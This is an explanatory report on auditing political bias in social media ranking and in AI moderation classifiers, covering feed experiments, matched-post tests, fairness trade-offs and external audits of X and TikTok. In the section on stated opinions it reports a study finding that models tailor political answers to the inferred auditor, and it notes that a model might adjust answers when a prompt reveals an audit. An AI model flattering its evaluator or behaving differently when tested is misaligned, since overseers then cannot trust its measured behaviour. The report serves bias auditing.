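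In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) found a clearer loss for platforms. They hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and participants saw fewer advertisements and spent less time on the sites. Hiding posts is a stronger measure than demoting them, and toxic content is a different category from political hostility. Still, fewer advertisements seen means less revenue, so a company considering demotion would have to take the result seriously.

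In the six-month study, by contrast, average use of X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2. The changes were about 20 seconds or less, and the researchers do not know why the platforms differ. They conclude that a company should not assume its current ranking is the best one for business. That is reasonable, but the averages cover all five rankings, including those that added or replaced posts, so they are weak evidence of how demotion alone affects use.

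The five rankings together made people's reported experiences slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes about the parties. The feed that ranked insults lower had no significant effect on experience. Stray and colleagues suspect that some of the added posts pushed out posts from friends and accounts that users valued. A platform that only moves existing posts down is less likely to do this, though it may still demote a friend's post.

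### Whether the effect lasts

No experiment has shown what happens after a platform stops demoting hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues asked their final questions the day after the treatment ended. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello notes that the effects might fade or build up over time.

The six-month study comes closer to showing whether the effect lasts. The small reduction in polarization was still there in the final survey in January 2025, three to four months after the new rankings began. Stray and colleagues say that users usually settle into a changed feed within about three months, so they probably measured the lasting level. But the data only show an effect while the new ranking was still running, with no sign that it was growing, so they do not support the project summary's description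 of the effects as "permanent, and potentially compounding".

### From volunteers to a whole platform

The classifier flagged about a third of the political posts on X, so a platform that applied the experiment's method to all its users would be hiding a large part of its political conversation to get a two-point shift. Demoting only the clearest cases would hide less speech, but the platform could no longer use the two-point result to predict the effect.

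Participants had also agreed to an altered feed and were paid, and about three quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience. Users who discovered that a platform was hiding so many political posts without their consent might become angry or distrustful, which a ten-day study of volunteers cannot measure. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, adds in the Science Media Centre Spain article that people willing to install such an extension may not resemble the general population.

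A result on one site may not hold on another. "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok," Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker write in a commentary on the X experiment, which Beckwith quotes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*. All the feed experiments above took place in the United States, and both the X experiment and the six-month study had about two Democrats for every Republican. A platform cannot use them to predict the effects in a country with many parties or in a year without an election.

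Some of these limits may make the benefits look smaller than they are. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones, so participants still saw many ordinary feeds. The researchers also expect the benefits to spread, because less polarized people share less polarizing material. They think politicians and journalists would write more constructively once hostile posts stopped reaching people.

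Authors could just as easily adapt in other ways, as publishers did when they turned to crime stories after Facebook's changes. Marta might learn which insults the model overlooks. None of the experiments could detect such changes, because an author who loses a few hundred readers because of a browser extension has no reason to notice.

For the same reason, none of the feed experiments measured what authors lose. Participants on X saw 91 percent fewer flagged posts, so a rough guess is that flagged posts would lose about nine tenths of their views in that feed if a platform applied the same rule to everyone. The gain, a slightly warmer feeling toward the other party, is spread over all readers, while the loss falls on the people who wrote the demoted posts, including those the model flagged by mistake.

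A platform could measure that loss directly. Mummalaneni et al. (2026) raised the reach of randomly chosen users' posts on Twitter, then followed those users for two weeks and recorded how long they spent on the site, how many tweets they wrote and how much they engaged with others. The same experiment with a penalty instead of a boost would show whether demoted authors write less, write differently or leave.

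## Testing the classifier for viewpoint bias

A classifier has a viewpoint bias if it scores comparable posts differently because of the political side they take. Anyone who can run the classifier can test for this by giving it pairs of posts that differ only in political side, comparing its mistakes on each side's real posts, checking it against other models, and repeating these tests as the model and the news change. Comparing how much reach each party loses can't reveal this bias, because one party's supporters may write more posts that fit the definition.

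### Matched posts

Marta's post about people who "voted for them" names no party, so an auditor can easily write two versions that differ only in the party named. One begins "If you voted Republican, you are not my neighbour" and the other "If you voted Democrat". A consistent difference between their scores must come from the party's name.

A single pair is weak evidence of bias, because a model's scores vary for trivial reasons. Suppose the auditor scores 1,000 pairs and the classifier flags only one version in 60 of them. If the party made no difference, those 60 would split roughly 30 to 30, and chance would rarely produce a split more uneven than 38 to 22. A split of 45 to 15 would be strong evidence of bias, with the classifier flagging insults to one party's voters 3 percentage points more often than the same insults to the other's.

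*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) reports a similar test with Austrian parties. Compared with a statement that carried no party name, language models rated the same statement more positively under the name of the Greens or the centre-left SPÖ, and more negatively under the name of the centre-right ÖVP or the far-right FPÖ. In an earlier experiment, only the names of the Greens and the FPÖ, the parties at the extremes, affected human coders' ratings. A platform can avoid some of this bias by not telling the model the author's party.

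Politicians' names have a similar effect. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 political sentences and had seven models judge the sentiment toward the person named. The models favoured left-wing politicians over far-right ones, and this bias was stronger and more consistent in larger models. Replacing the real names with invented ones made the judgments somewhat more reliable. A platform could also replace names before scoring posts, but the model would then lose any context the names provide.

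A matched test also needs controls. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models whether social media posts were true and changed only the poster's job, for example from line cook to accountant. As a control, they changed details that could not matter, such as the poster's star sign, to see how much the answers varied without a relevant change. They set their rules for declaring a bias before they had any data, so they could not adjust the rules to fit the results.

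In an October 2026 test of seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none responded with more doubt to people with lower-status jobs, but all seven did when the poster's account showed two earlier posts rated false. Grox, X's content-analysis component, can also load an author's history and earlier safety labels. In a system like that, one wrong flag could make the next one more likely, so an auditor should score the same posts with and without the author's record.

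Matched pairs work only if both versions mean the same thing. For this reason, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, used 34 pairs of neutral group names and avoided stereotypes. Party names can be swapped in Marta's post, but "woke" and "MAGA" are not equivalents, and switching sides in a post about abortion changes its argument. A classifier could pass every matched test and still miss insults that only one side uses.

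### Error rates on real posts

To catch those cases, the auditor needs people to label random samples of real posts from each side. The auditor first has to work out which side each author is on. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used two methods based on whom a user follows or is connected to, and a third in which a language model read the user's posts. They kept only users on whom at least two methods agreed. A guess about someone's politics is sensitive information, so a platform should make it only for the audit sample and then delete it.

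A panel with equal numbers from each side then labels the posts, and the auditor compares the classifier's recall (the share of hostile posts it finds) and false positive rate for the two sides. Suppose sides A and B each publish 10,000 posts, and 4 percent of A's and 8 percent of B's meet the definition of hostility. The classifier has a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent for both sides.

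| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hostile posts | 400 | 800 |
| Hostile posts flagged | 320 | 640 |
| Other posts flagged | 192 | 184 |
| Total flagged | 512 | 824 |
| Share of all posts flagged | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 62.5% | 77.7% |

Supporters of either side could cite accurate figures to complain of bias. Side B loses reach on 61 percent more posts than side A, but 37.5 percent of the flags on side A's posts are wrong, compared with 22.3 percent of those on side B's.

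### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose the platform tries to satisfy side B by raising the threshold for side B's posts until the classifier flags only 512 of them. Recall for side B might then fall to 55 percent, with 440 correct flags and 72 wrong ones. In that case, 360 hostile posts by side B would keep their reach, compared with 80 by side A. The gap in precision would also widen, because 86 percent of the flags on side B would be correct.

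The platform could instead try to satisfy side A by raising the threshold for A's posts until the flags on both sides are equally reliable. Recall for side A might fall to 70 percent, with 280 correct flags and 80 wrong ones. An acceptable post from side A would then have a 0.8 percent chance of losing reach, while one from side B would still have a 2 percent chance.

The invented recall figures affect only the size of these gaps. The share of a side's posts that the classifier flags is:

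share flagged = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × base rate

If a classifier has the same recall and false positive rate for both sides, it will flag a larger share of posts from the side with the higher base rate of hostile posts, as long as its recall is higher than its false positive rate. If the two rates are equal, the classifier is useless because it flags hostile and acceptable posts equally often. Precision will also be higher for the side with the higher base rate, unless the classifier never flags an acceptable post. So if the sides break the rule at different rates, a useful classifier that sometimes flags acceptable posts cannot combine equal error rates with either equal precision or equal shares of posts flagged.

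A platform therefore has to choose, and equal error rates are the best default. With equal error rates, authors who follow the rule run the same risk of being wrongly flagged whichever side they are on, and readers get the same protection from either side's hostile posts. Equal numbers of flags would require the platform to excuse hostility from the side that posts more of it. The platform should still publish the precision for each side, because side A's supporters are right that a larger share of their demotions are mistakes.

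### Unequal sanctions and slanted labels

The best-known case of unequal sanctions involves account suspensions on Twitter. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a *Nature* study of 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump in October 2020 and half one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

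The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The researchers concluded that a neutral policy against misinformation would have led to more suspensions among Trump supporters, so the gap in suspensions is not evidence of bias. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't rule out bias, because they could not observe why Twitter suspended each account.

The obvious objection is that fact-checkers who rate news sites may be biased. If they lean left, they may rate conservative sites as poor, and the study would then use one bias to excuse another. The same problem could make a biased classifier of political posts look fair. Suppose that only 400 of side B's posts are really hostile, and the panel wrongly labels another 400 heated but acceptable posts as hostile. The classifier's measured recall and false positive rate would still be those in the table.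 But if it flagged 80 percent of both groups of 400, it would wrongly flag 504 of side B's 9,600 acceptable posts, a false positive rate of 5.25 percent, compared with 2 percent for side A.

Mosleh and the other researchers tested this objection by having eight professional fact-checkers and a balanced panel of Republicans and Democrats rate the same 60 news sites. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that the panel had 970 members. The result held even when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings, which is hard to explain by left-wing bias among the raters.

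Balanced raters don't remove every slant, though, because someone still chooses which category and period to study. As Reason points out, Trump's supporters were bound to share more false claims about a stolen election in 2020, and Democrats probably shared more dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016. The study also rated websites rather than individual claims. A low-quality website can publish a true story, and many posts contain no link.

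Renault and colleagues addressed the last point with Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts. Users propose notes, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Of the notes proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024, 60 percent were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes that people from both sides found helpful, 70 percent were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Republicans did not post more than Democrats on X, so the volume of posts doesn't explain the gap.

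Raters found 10.4 percent of the notes on Republicans' posts helpful, but only 6.8 percent of those on Democrats' posts. If volunteers were flagging Republicans on weaker grounds, the notes on Republicans' posts should have been rated helpful less often. This is evidence against the concern that, if most of the volunteers were Democrats, they might have missed misleading posts by Democrats. The rating system couldn't fix that problem, because raters only judge notes that someone has written.

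Hostility is harder to label than misinformation because facts can't settle whether Marta's post is contemptuous. Research is mixed on whether the two sides would agree. Solomon and colleagues found in 2024 that partisans agree on which hate speech to censor but don't know it. Appel, Pan and Roberts found in 2023 that partisans' conflict over moderation goes beyond disagreement about facts. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), which cites both, concludes that underrepresenting some groups among labellers leads to unequal protection from posts that people find toxic.

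An auditor can check how much this matters by calculating the error rates three times, using only side A's raters, then only side B's, then only the labels on which both agree. If the classifier looks fair all three times, biased labels are unlikely to explain its apparent fairness. If it looks fair only with side A's raters, the platform needs to resolve the two sides' disagreement about its definition before it can measure the classifier's bias.

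### Disagreement between models

Running a second model on the same posts costs little and needs no human labels. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They combined 125 group names, including 17 for ideologies, with the same set of hateful, neutral or positive phrases, so that only the target group changed.

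For hateful sentences about "woke people", average scores ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 for the one from Mistral, a French AI company. Part of that gap exists because Mistral's service gives higher scores in general. It averaged 0.943 across all groups, so it scored these sentences no more harshly than usual. OpenAI's service averaged at least 0.58 across all groups, so it was more lenient than usual with these sentences. An auditor should therefore compare each model's score for a political group with that model's average before comparing models.

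Some differences between the classifiers went beyond scale. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about "alt-right members" an average score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave them 0.000. Mistral's scores apparently depended on the group's name, while GPT-4o's depended on what the sentences said about the group. A platform using Mistral's service could demote a post for mentioning a movement, whether the author admired it or was reporting on it.

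Changing the threshold may not fix such differences. Fasching and Lelkes found that the score at which general-purpose models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "hate speech" varied by target group. The OpenAI and Mistral services each applied one cutoff to all groups, about 0.40 and 0.63 respectively. But a fixed cutoff does not help if the scores depend on the target. The test sentences were also built from templates, which leave out the coded language and local references in real posts.

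Models applying the same written policy still disagree on some posts. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the same Bluesky rules, the models' agreement on posts that Bluesky had moderated was 0.78 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. Two of the researchers then judged the disagreements, and their preferred model varied with the type of case. So a platform cannot settle a disagreement just by trusting the model with the better overall record.

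Agreement between models can also mislead. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used GPT-4o to measure the slant of television stations, then repeated the work with models from xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek in case GPT-4o was biased. The difference between left- and right-leaning stations appeared with every model, which rules out a quirk of one company's model but not a bias that all five share, perhaps because they learned from similar text. For a classifier of political posts, the most useful cases are those that only one model flags. If most of them come from one political side, people should label those posts first.

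### Repeating the tests

A test result can become outdated when the developer updates the model. AI Watchman, a monitoring project by Dai and colleagues, is the best example of a test designed to be repeated. Every two weeks it runs the same texts through GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and OpenAI's moderation service, and publishes the results on a website with charts by topic. The researchers noticed the sudden rise in refusals about Israel in August 2025 because they had earlier results to compare it with.

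Two of their design choices would suit a platform. They used Wikipedia text because it is calm and contains little abuse, so a model that rejects it is probably reacting to the subject rather than the tone. They also grouped their topics into 52 broader categories to make the results easier to chart and explore. Grouping would make a platform less likely to mistake a chance change in one topic for a real one. The platform could also include calm posts for and against abortion, gun control or a war, and check whether their hostility scores rise.

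Language also matters, so the project tests DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. It found that DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI's models, often rejected topics that are sensitive in China. Platforms using Chinese and American models could therefore fail on different topics. Because the project mostly measures refusals, it gives early warning of a change but doesn't estimate how many posts would be wrongly demoted.

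### Stated opinions and classification errors

A classifier errs when it flags a post that doesn't meet the definition or misses one that does. These errors are distinct from the political opinions a model states, just as a human judge's errors are distinct from the judge's opinions. Critics often argue that a language model must moderate unfairly because it leans left on political questionnaires. Many studies have found such a lean, but it doesn't by itself show that the model misclassifies posts.

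The questionnaires themselves are unreliable. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers from six models and changed only what the asker said about themselves. When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of 500 survey questions that divide Americans. The figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

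Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. They asked the models who was likely to be asking an anonymous survey question, and 94 percent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time. So a left-wing answer in an audit may partly reflect the model's guess about the auditor.

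The models moved about eight times as far for a conservative user as for a progressive one, probably in part because they already leaned left and had little room to move further. Törnberg and Schimmel still treat the lean as real when the questions are asked in the usual way, but their study shows that one questionnaire score cannot describe how a model will behave with other users.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also cites evidence that measured leanings change with the topic, the model's size and the wording of the question. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire, in 300 variations. Most models scored as left-libertarian, but wording, language and answer format changed their scores considerably. A small model that answers at random appears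 moderate, because random answers average out to the exact centre of the test.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, ask models whether they support real posts by politicians instead of giving them questionnaires. They use 4,600 posts from 23 countries, divided between ruling and opposition parties, and discard cases in which a model's answer depends on the prompt. Most models supported posts by Ukrainian political groups and opposed those by Russia's ruling party. This test measures opinions, but a platform could use the same posts to look for scoring errors. If a model flags acceptable posts as hostile more often when it opposes them, its opinions are affecting its scores.

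The most direct evidence on that link comes from experiments that give a model a political identity and then have it moderate. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) used 400 extreme personas (short descriptions of invented people) per model. Overall accuracy at spotting hate speech hardly changed, with one model scoring 80.8 percent without a persona and an average of 81.3 percent with one. But personas did affect how readily models flagged posts. The largest text model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled 36.7 percent of a general sample as hate speech with libertarian-left personas and 31.5 percent with authoritarian-right ones.

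The effect was larger on 688 Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled as hateful toward political groups. The table gives the share of these posts that each model detected.

| Target of the hateful post | Model | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 41.5% |
| Republicans | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2% | 40.6% |
| Democrats | Qwen2.5 32B | 49.8% | 44.4% |
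| Republicans | Qwen2.5 32B | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| Democrats | Llama 3.1 70B | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Republicans | Llama 3.1 70B | 55.5% | 68.0% |

With left-wing personas, the smallest model was stricter about hatred toward either party, while the two larger models protected the persona's own side. A platform that checked only overall accuracy would have missed this. All 688 posts were hateful, so the experiment measures recall but not false positives. The personas were also deliberately extreme, and no sensible platform would write one into its prompt. The experiment shows that a model can moderate in a partisan way when instructed to take a side, but not that a model with a mild left-wing lean does so unprompted.

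Evidence from other tasks and models suggests a weaker link. Debevc and colleagues found that political personas had modest effects on hate-speech detection compared with model size and the group under attack, and that no simple rule linked a model's position on the compass to its errors. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, report that models with more safety training resisted political personas better and were more accurate than models with little (69.0 percent compared with 64.1 percent). All the models handled irony badly, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. A platform should therefore check a model's stated confidence against human labels before using it as a threshold.

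A model's stated politics is a poor predictor of its classification errors. It hints at their direction, since most questionnaires find that models favour the left, and so did the tests with party names and politicians' names. But it doesn't give an error rate, and it can change with the person asking. An auditor should measure errors directly, using the exact prompt that runs on the live system. The prompt shouldn't mention an audit or who commissioned it, because the model might adjust its answers to suit.

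### A minimum audit

An audit the size of the worked example is affordable because scoring posts is cheap and people need to label only some of them. The platform scores 10,000 random political posts from each side. The panel then labels every flagged post (about 1,340 in the example) and 2,000 random unflagged posts from each side, for a total of roughly 5,300 posts.

Labelling every flagged post gives a precise false positive rate, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points on each side. The audit would usually detect a gap of 0.6 points, such as 2.0 percent for one side and 2.6 for the other. Recall is less certain, because few of the unflagged posts will be hostile. Its margin of error would be about 8 points for side A and 5 for side B, so the audit could miss a moderate gap in recall. Labelling more unflagged posts would narrow these margins.

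Each post needs at least six raters, three from each side, none of whom work for the platform. They should see the published definition but not the score or the author's name, and the platform should mix flagged and unflagged posts. At half a minute per judgment, the work takes about 270 hours. A post counts as hostile if at least two raters from each side say so. In countries with many parties, the platform can recruit supporters of the government and the opposition, as Osman and colleagues did when choosing politicians. Fluent speakers have to label the posts in each language separately.

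| Test | Size | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Matched posts, with controls | 1,000 pairs | Before any change to the prompt, model or threshold, and every two weeks |
| Fixed set of real posts, to detect changes in the model | 20,000 posts | Every two weeks |
| Other models on the same posts | Two models from other developers | With each panel audit |
| Fresh posts with panel labels | 10,000 posts per side | Before launch, twice a year, and two months before a national election |

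Like AlDahoul and Zaki, the platform should write down its decision rule before collecting data. For instance, the classifier could fail if the sides' false positive rates differ by more than one percentage point. If it fails, the platform should suspend the demotion until a revised classifier passes on new posts.

The published report should include the definition, the model version, the threshold, the number of posts scored and flagged on each side, the matched-pair results, and any changes since the last audit. It should also give precision, recall and false positive rates with margins of error, calculated from each side's labels as well as from the agreed ones. With those figures, side A's supporters can see that more of the flags on their posts are wrong, side B's can see why they receive more flags, and both can check whether the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate for both sides.

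## Auditing a platform's political skew from outside

Researchers, journalists and campaigners rarely have access to a platform's classifier or its scores, so they have to infer any political skew from which posts appear in a feed and how many views each post gets. They use four main methods.

| Method | What researchers compare | What else could explain a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Newest-first comparison | A ranked feed and a feed of the newest posts | Ranking by predicted engagement, with no rule about politics |
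| Shared data | The feeds and reactions of volunteers | The volunteers' own past behaviour, which shaped their feeds |
| Test accounts | The feeds of accounts that researchers control | The way the test accounts behave |
| Views per follower | Different authors' views, relative to their follower counts | Differences between the authors' audiences |

Differences in how audiences react to posts complicate all four methods. Suppose a supporter of Ana Ruiz and a supporter of her opponent each have 10,000 followers and publish one post, and the platform gives each post 1,000 initial views. If each view of the first post leads on average to 0.5 further views, and each view of the second to 0.2, the formula for resharing gives totals of 2,000 and 1,250. The first post gets 60 percent more views although the platform treated both alike. An outsider who saw only the totals might conclude that the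 platform had demoted the second.

Platforms also change how they rank posts. The studies of X below use no data from after 2024, and X has since replaced its ranking system.

### Ranked and newest-first feeds

X users can choose between the ranked For You feed and the Following feed, which in 2023 showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds between July and September 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

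Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, those who switched to the algorithmic For You feed became more conservative on current issues. Compared with those who stayed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. People who moved from For You to the newest-first feed did not change their views on these issues. Neither switch affected party allegiance or hostility toward the other party.

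Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. Those who switched to For You began following more conservative activists, whose posts then reached their newest-first feeds too. By the end, those feeds contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who never switched. A newest-first feed therefore reflects earlier recommendations, so comparing it with a ranked feed can understate the algorithm's influence. The result also depends on the quarter of participants who had chosen the newest-first feed before the study, and they may react differently from other users.

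Several hundred participants used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts in their For You and newest-first feeds. News organisations wrote 26.7 percent of the posts in the newest-first feeds but only 11.3 percent of those in For You, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent. Gauthier and colleagues write that the algorithm "demotes" traditional media, meaning that For You displays their posts less often. Posts in For You had almost five times as many likes on average, so a system that only predicted engagement could have produced the same gap, and the finding does not show that X penalised news.

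*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) describes an experiment Twitter ran before Musk bought the company. Twitter's ranking favoured right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied, but the experiment found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much that politician gained from the ranking. A party can gain as a group because a few of its members gain a great deal.

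### Feeds that users share

In February 2023, researchers collected the ranked and newest-first Twitter feeds of 806 Americans at the same moment. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked for them. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) used the same data to examine why right-leaning accounts gained more exposure from ranking than others.

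The right-leaning accounts gained whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. But the advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for each account's verification status, its posting style, and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. Accounts tended to gain if they posted agitating material or if Musk replied to or retweeted them. In a politically balanced sample of 376 people, Musk's account appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 and the newest-first feeds of 94.

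This is evidence against a simple rule favouring right-wing opinions, but it doesn't rule out a political skew. If the ranking favours accounts the owner replies to, and he replies to one side more often, that side gains reach. Adjusting for his attention removes this effect from the estimate, but readers' feeds still lean toward that side.

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, published in the journal *PNAS* in August 2026, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. A language model rated the posts for 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and security, and the team compared the values in the posts that For You favoured with the values participants said they held. Press reports, such as Bonk (2026), *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts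 Democrats*, described the study as evidence about "ragebait", posts written to provoke anger, but the researchers did not measure anger.

The team considered only posts from accounts that participants already followed. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), the match between participants' values and those in the posts available to them was 0.30. The match with the values that For You favoured was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

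Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the difference between the parties. Twitter's 2023 code weighted predicted replies far more heavily than predicted likes. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly toward posts that did not. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike and X counts those replies as interest, X will show them more such posts. The researchers say this mechanism still needs a causal test, and 404 Media also describes the reason for the gap as unclear in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

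The evidence on replies is thin because the analysis used 961 reactions from 149 people, and about 7 percent were replies, which would be roughly 65. A simpler explanation is also possible. For You favoured posts expressing tradition, security and obedience to rules over posts expressing caring. If Democrats rank the favoured values lower, their match would be worse even if they never replied to anyone.

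Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said X has since cut its recommendations of anger-provoking posts by an order of magnitude, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率*, 2026). Researchers would have to repeat the study to find out how much the feeds have changed.

### Accounts that researchers control

Researchers can avoid the effect of volunteers' past likes and follows by creating test accounts, often called sock puppets, and deciding what each one does. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) applied the method to Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with test accounts and found that TikTok favoured Republican-aligned content. TikTok suits the method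 because its algorithm selects almost everything in the main feed.

Most test accounts follow a script, such as liking every post from a given list of accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* replaced the script with a language model. The researchers wrote 14 personas, each with an age, a gender, a home town and political views taken from survey research. GPT-4o read posts on X as one of these personas and chose whether to like each post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. X's verification checks blocked some of the 1,120 planned accounts, and 826 ran. Between 5 and 28 November 2024, just after the presidential election, the researchers recorded more than 200,000 posts from the For You and Following feeds.

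Toxic posts were 39 percent more common in For You than in Following, and posts that set groups against each other were 32 percent more common. Left-leaning accounts saw 80 percent more toxic posts in For You, while right-leaning accounts saw no significant change. Both kinds of account saw more right-leaning posts in For You, and right-leaning accounts also saw 17 percent fewer left-leaning posts. The table compares these feeds with those that Gauthier and colleagues collected. The first figure in each pair is the share of posts in the newest-first feed, and the second is the share in For You.

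| | Real users, summer 2023 | AI agents, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 46.5% → 50.2% | 38.0% → 43.4% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% → 17.1% | 14.9% → 18.4% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% → 33.0% | 6.5% → 6.1% |

Both audits found that For You raised the share of conservative posts by about three points. Their figures for liberal posts are very different, partly because each team decided for itself which posts counted as liberal. The AI-agent team found that standard classifiers did poorly at recognising political and polarizing posts from the election period, probably because they lacked the context. The team instead wrote detailed definitions for a newer language model and checked the results against 200 hand-labelled tweets. A random sample of that size would contain only about 13 liberal tweets, too few to measure errors on them well. A platform that used a standard classifier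 could face the same problem during an election.

The newest-first Following feeds were not a neutral baseline here either. Eight of the 14 personas leaned left, yet their feeds as a group contained more than twice as many conservative posts as liberal ones. The agents had chosen which accounts to follow from a list X suggested. If that list leaned right, comparing the two feeds would miss that part of the skew.

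The agents also behaved unlike most people. They opened the replies under 57 percent of the posts they saw, liked 6 percent and followed only 13 new accounts in total. If X treated opening the replies as a sign of interest, it may have shown the agents more posts that start arguments, and the audit would then have measured how X responds to unusual behavior. X may also treat new accounts differently from established ones.

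The method is strongest when researchers change one detail of a persona and keep its behaviour fixed. The team gave some copies of each persona a different age, gender or location. These changes had no consistent effect on average, but 26 of the 252 tests were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. An auditor could use the same design to test whether X treats readers differently by age or region, but could learn little from it about how X treats authors, because the agents never posted.

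### Views per follower

Researchers who study how widely authors' posts are seen usually start from the public view count. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2026) divided each post's views by its author's followers, so a post with 500 views from an account with 10,000 followers scores 0.05. They calculated this for 1.8 million original posts about military aid to Ukraine, from November 2022 to March 2023, and 7.2 million about the 2024 US election.

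Posts with links to other sites had much lower scores. In the Ukraine data, the median was 0.246 for posts without a link and 0.033 for posts that linked to a news outlet. In the election data, the medians were 0.056 and 0.012. Political stance made little difference. Ordinary users who supported Trump had a median of 0.049, and those who opposed him had a median of 0.048. The political leaning of the linked news outlet also mattered little, although links to left-wing outlets scored slightly lower in the election data.

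Galeazzi and colleagues conclude that Twitter penalised links, because the gap appeared in both debates and for every kind of source. That is plausible, but readers who follow a link leave the site and may be less likely to like or share the post. A system that ranks by predicted engagement would then place such posts lower even without a rule about links. Accounts that post mostly links may also have many inactive followers. Comparing posts with and without links by the same author would rule out the second explanation but not the first.

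Gaps between individual accounts were much larger. The median was 0.084 for the Ukrainian news outlet The Kyiv Independent and 0.007 for the Russian state outlet RT, although readers reposted both at similar rates. Trump's median was 0.132 and Kamala Harris's was 0.030. Galeazzi and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have favoured Trump, because his readers were less likely than Harris's to repost what they saw.

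But a low repost rate can result from wide reach, because a post that spreads beyond an author's supporters reaches more people who would never repost it. Harris also had 467 posts in the data to Trump's 223, so each of hers may have competed with more posts for her followers' attention. EU sanctions since 2022 may have kept some of RT's followers from seeing its posts. Any of these could be true alongside a deliberate change in reach.

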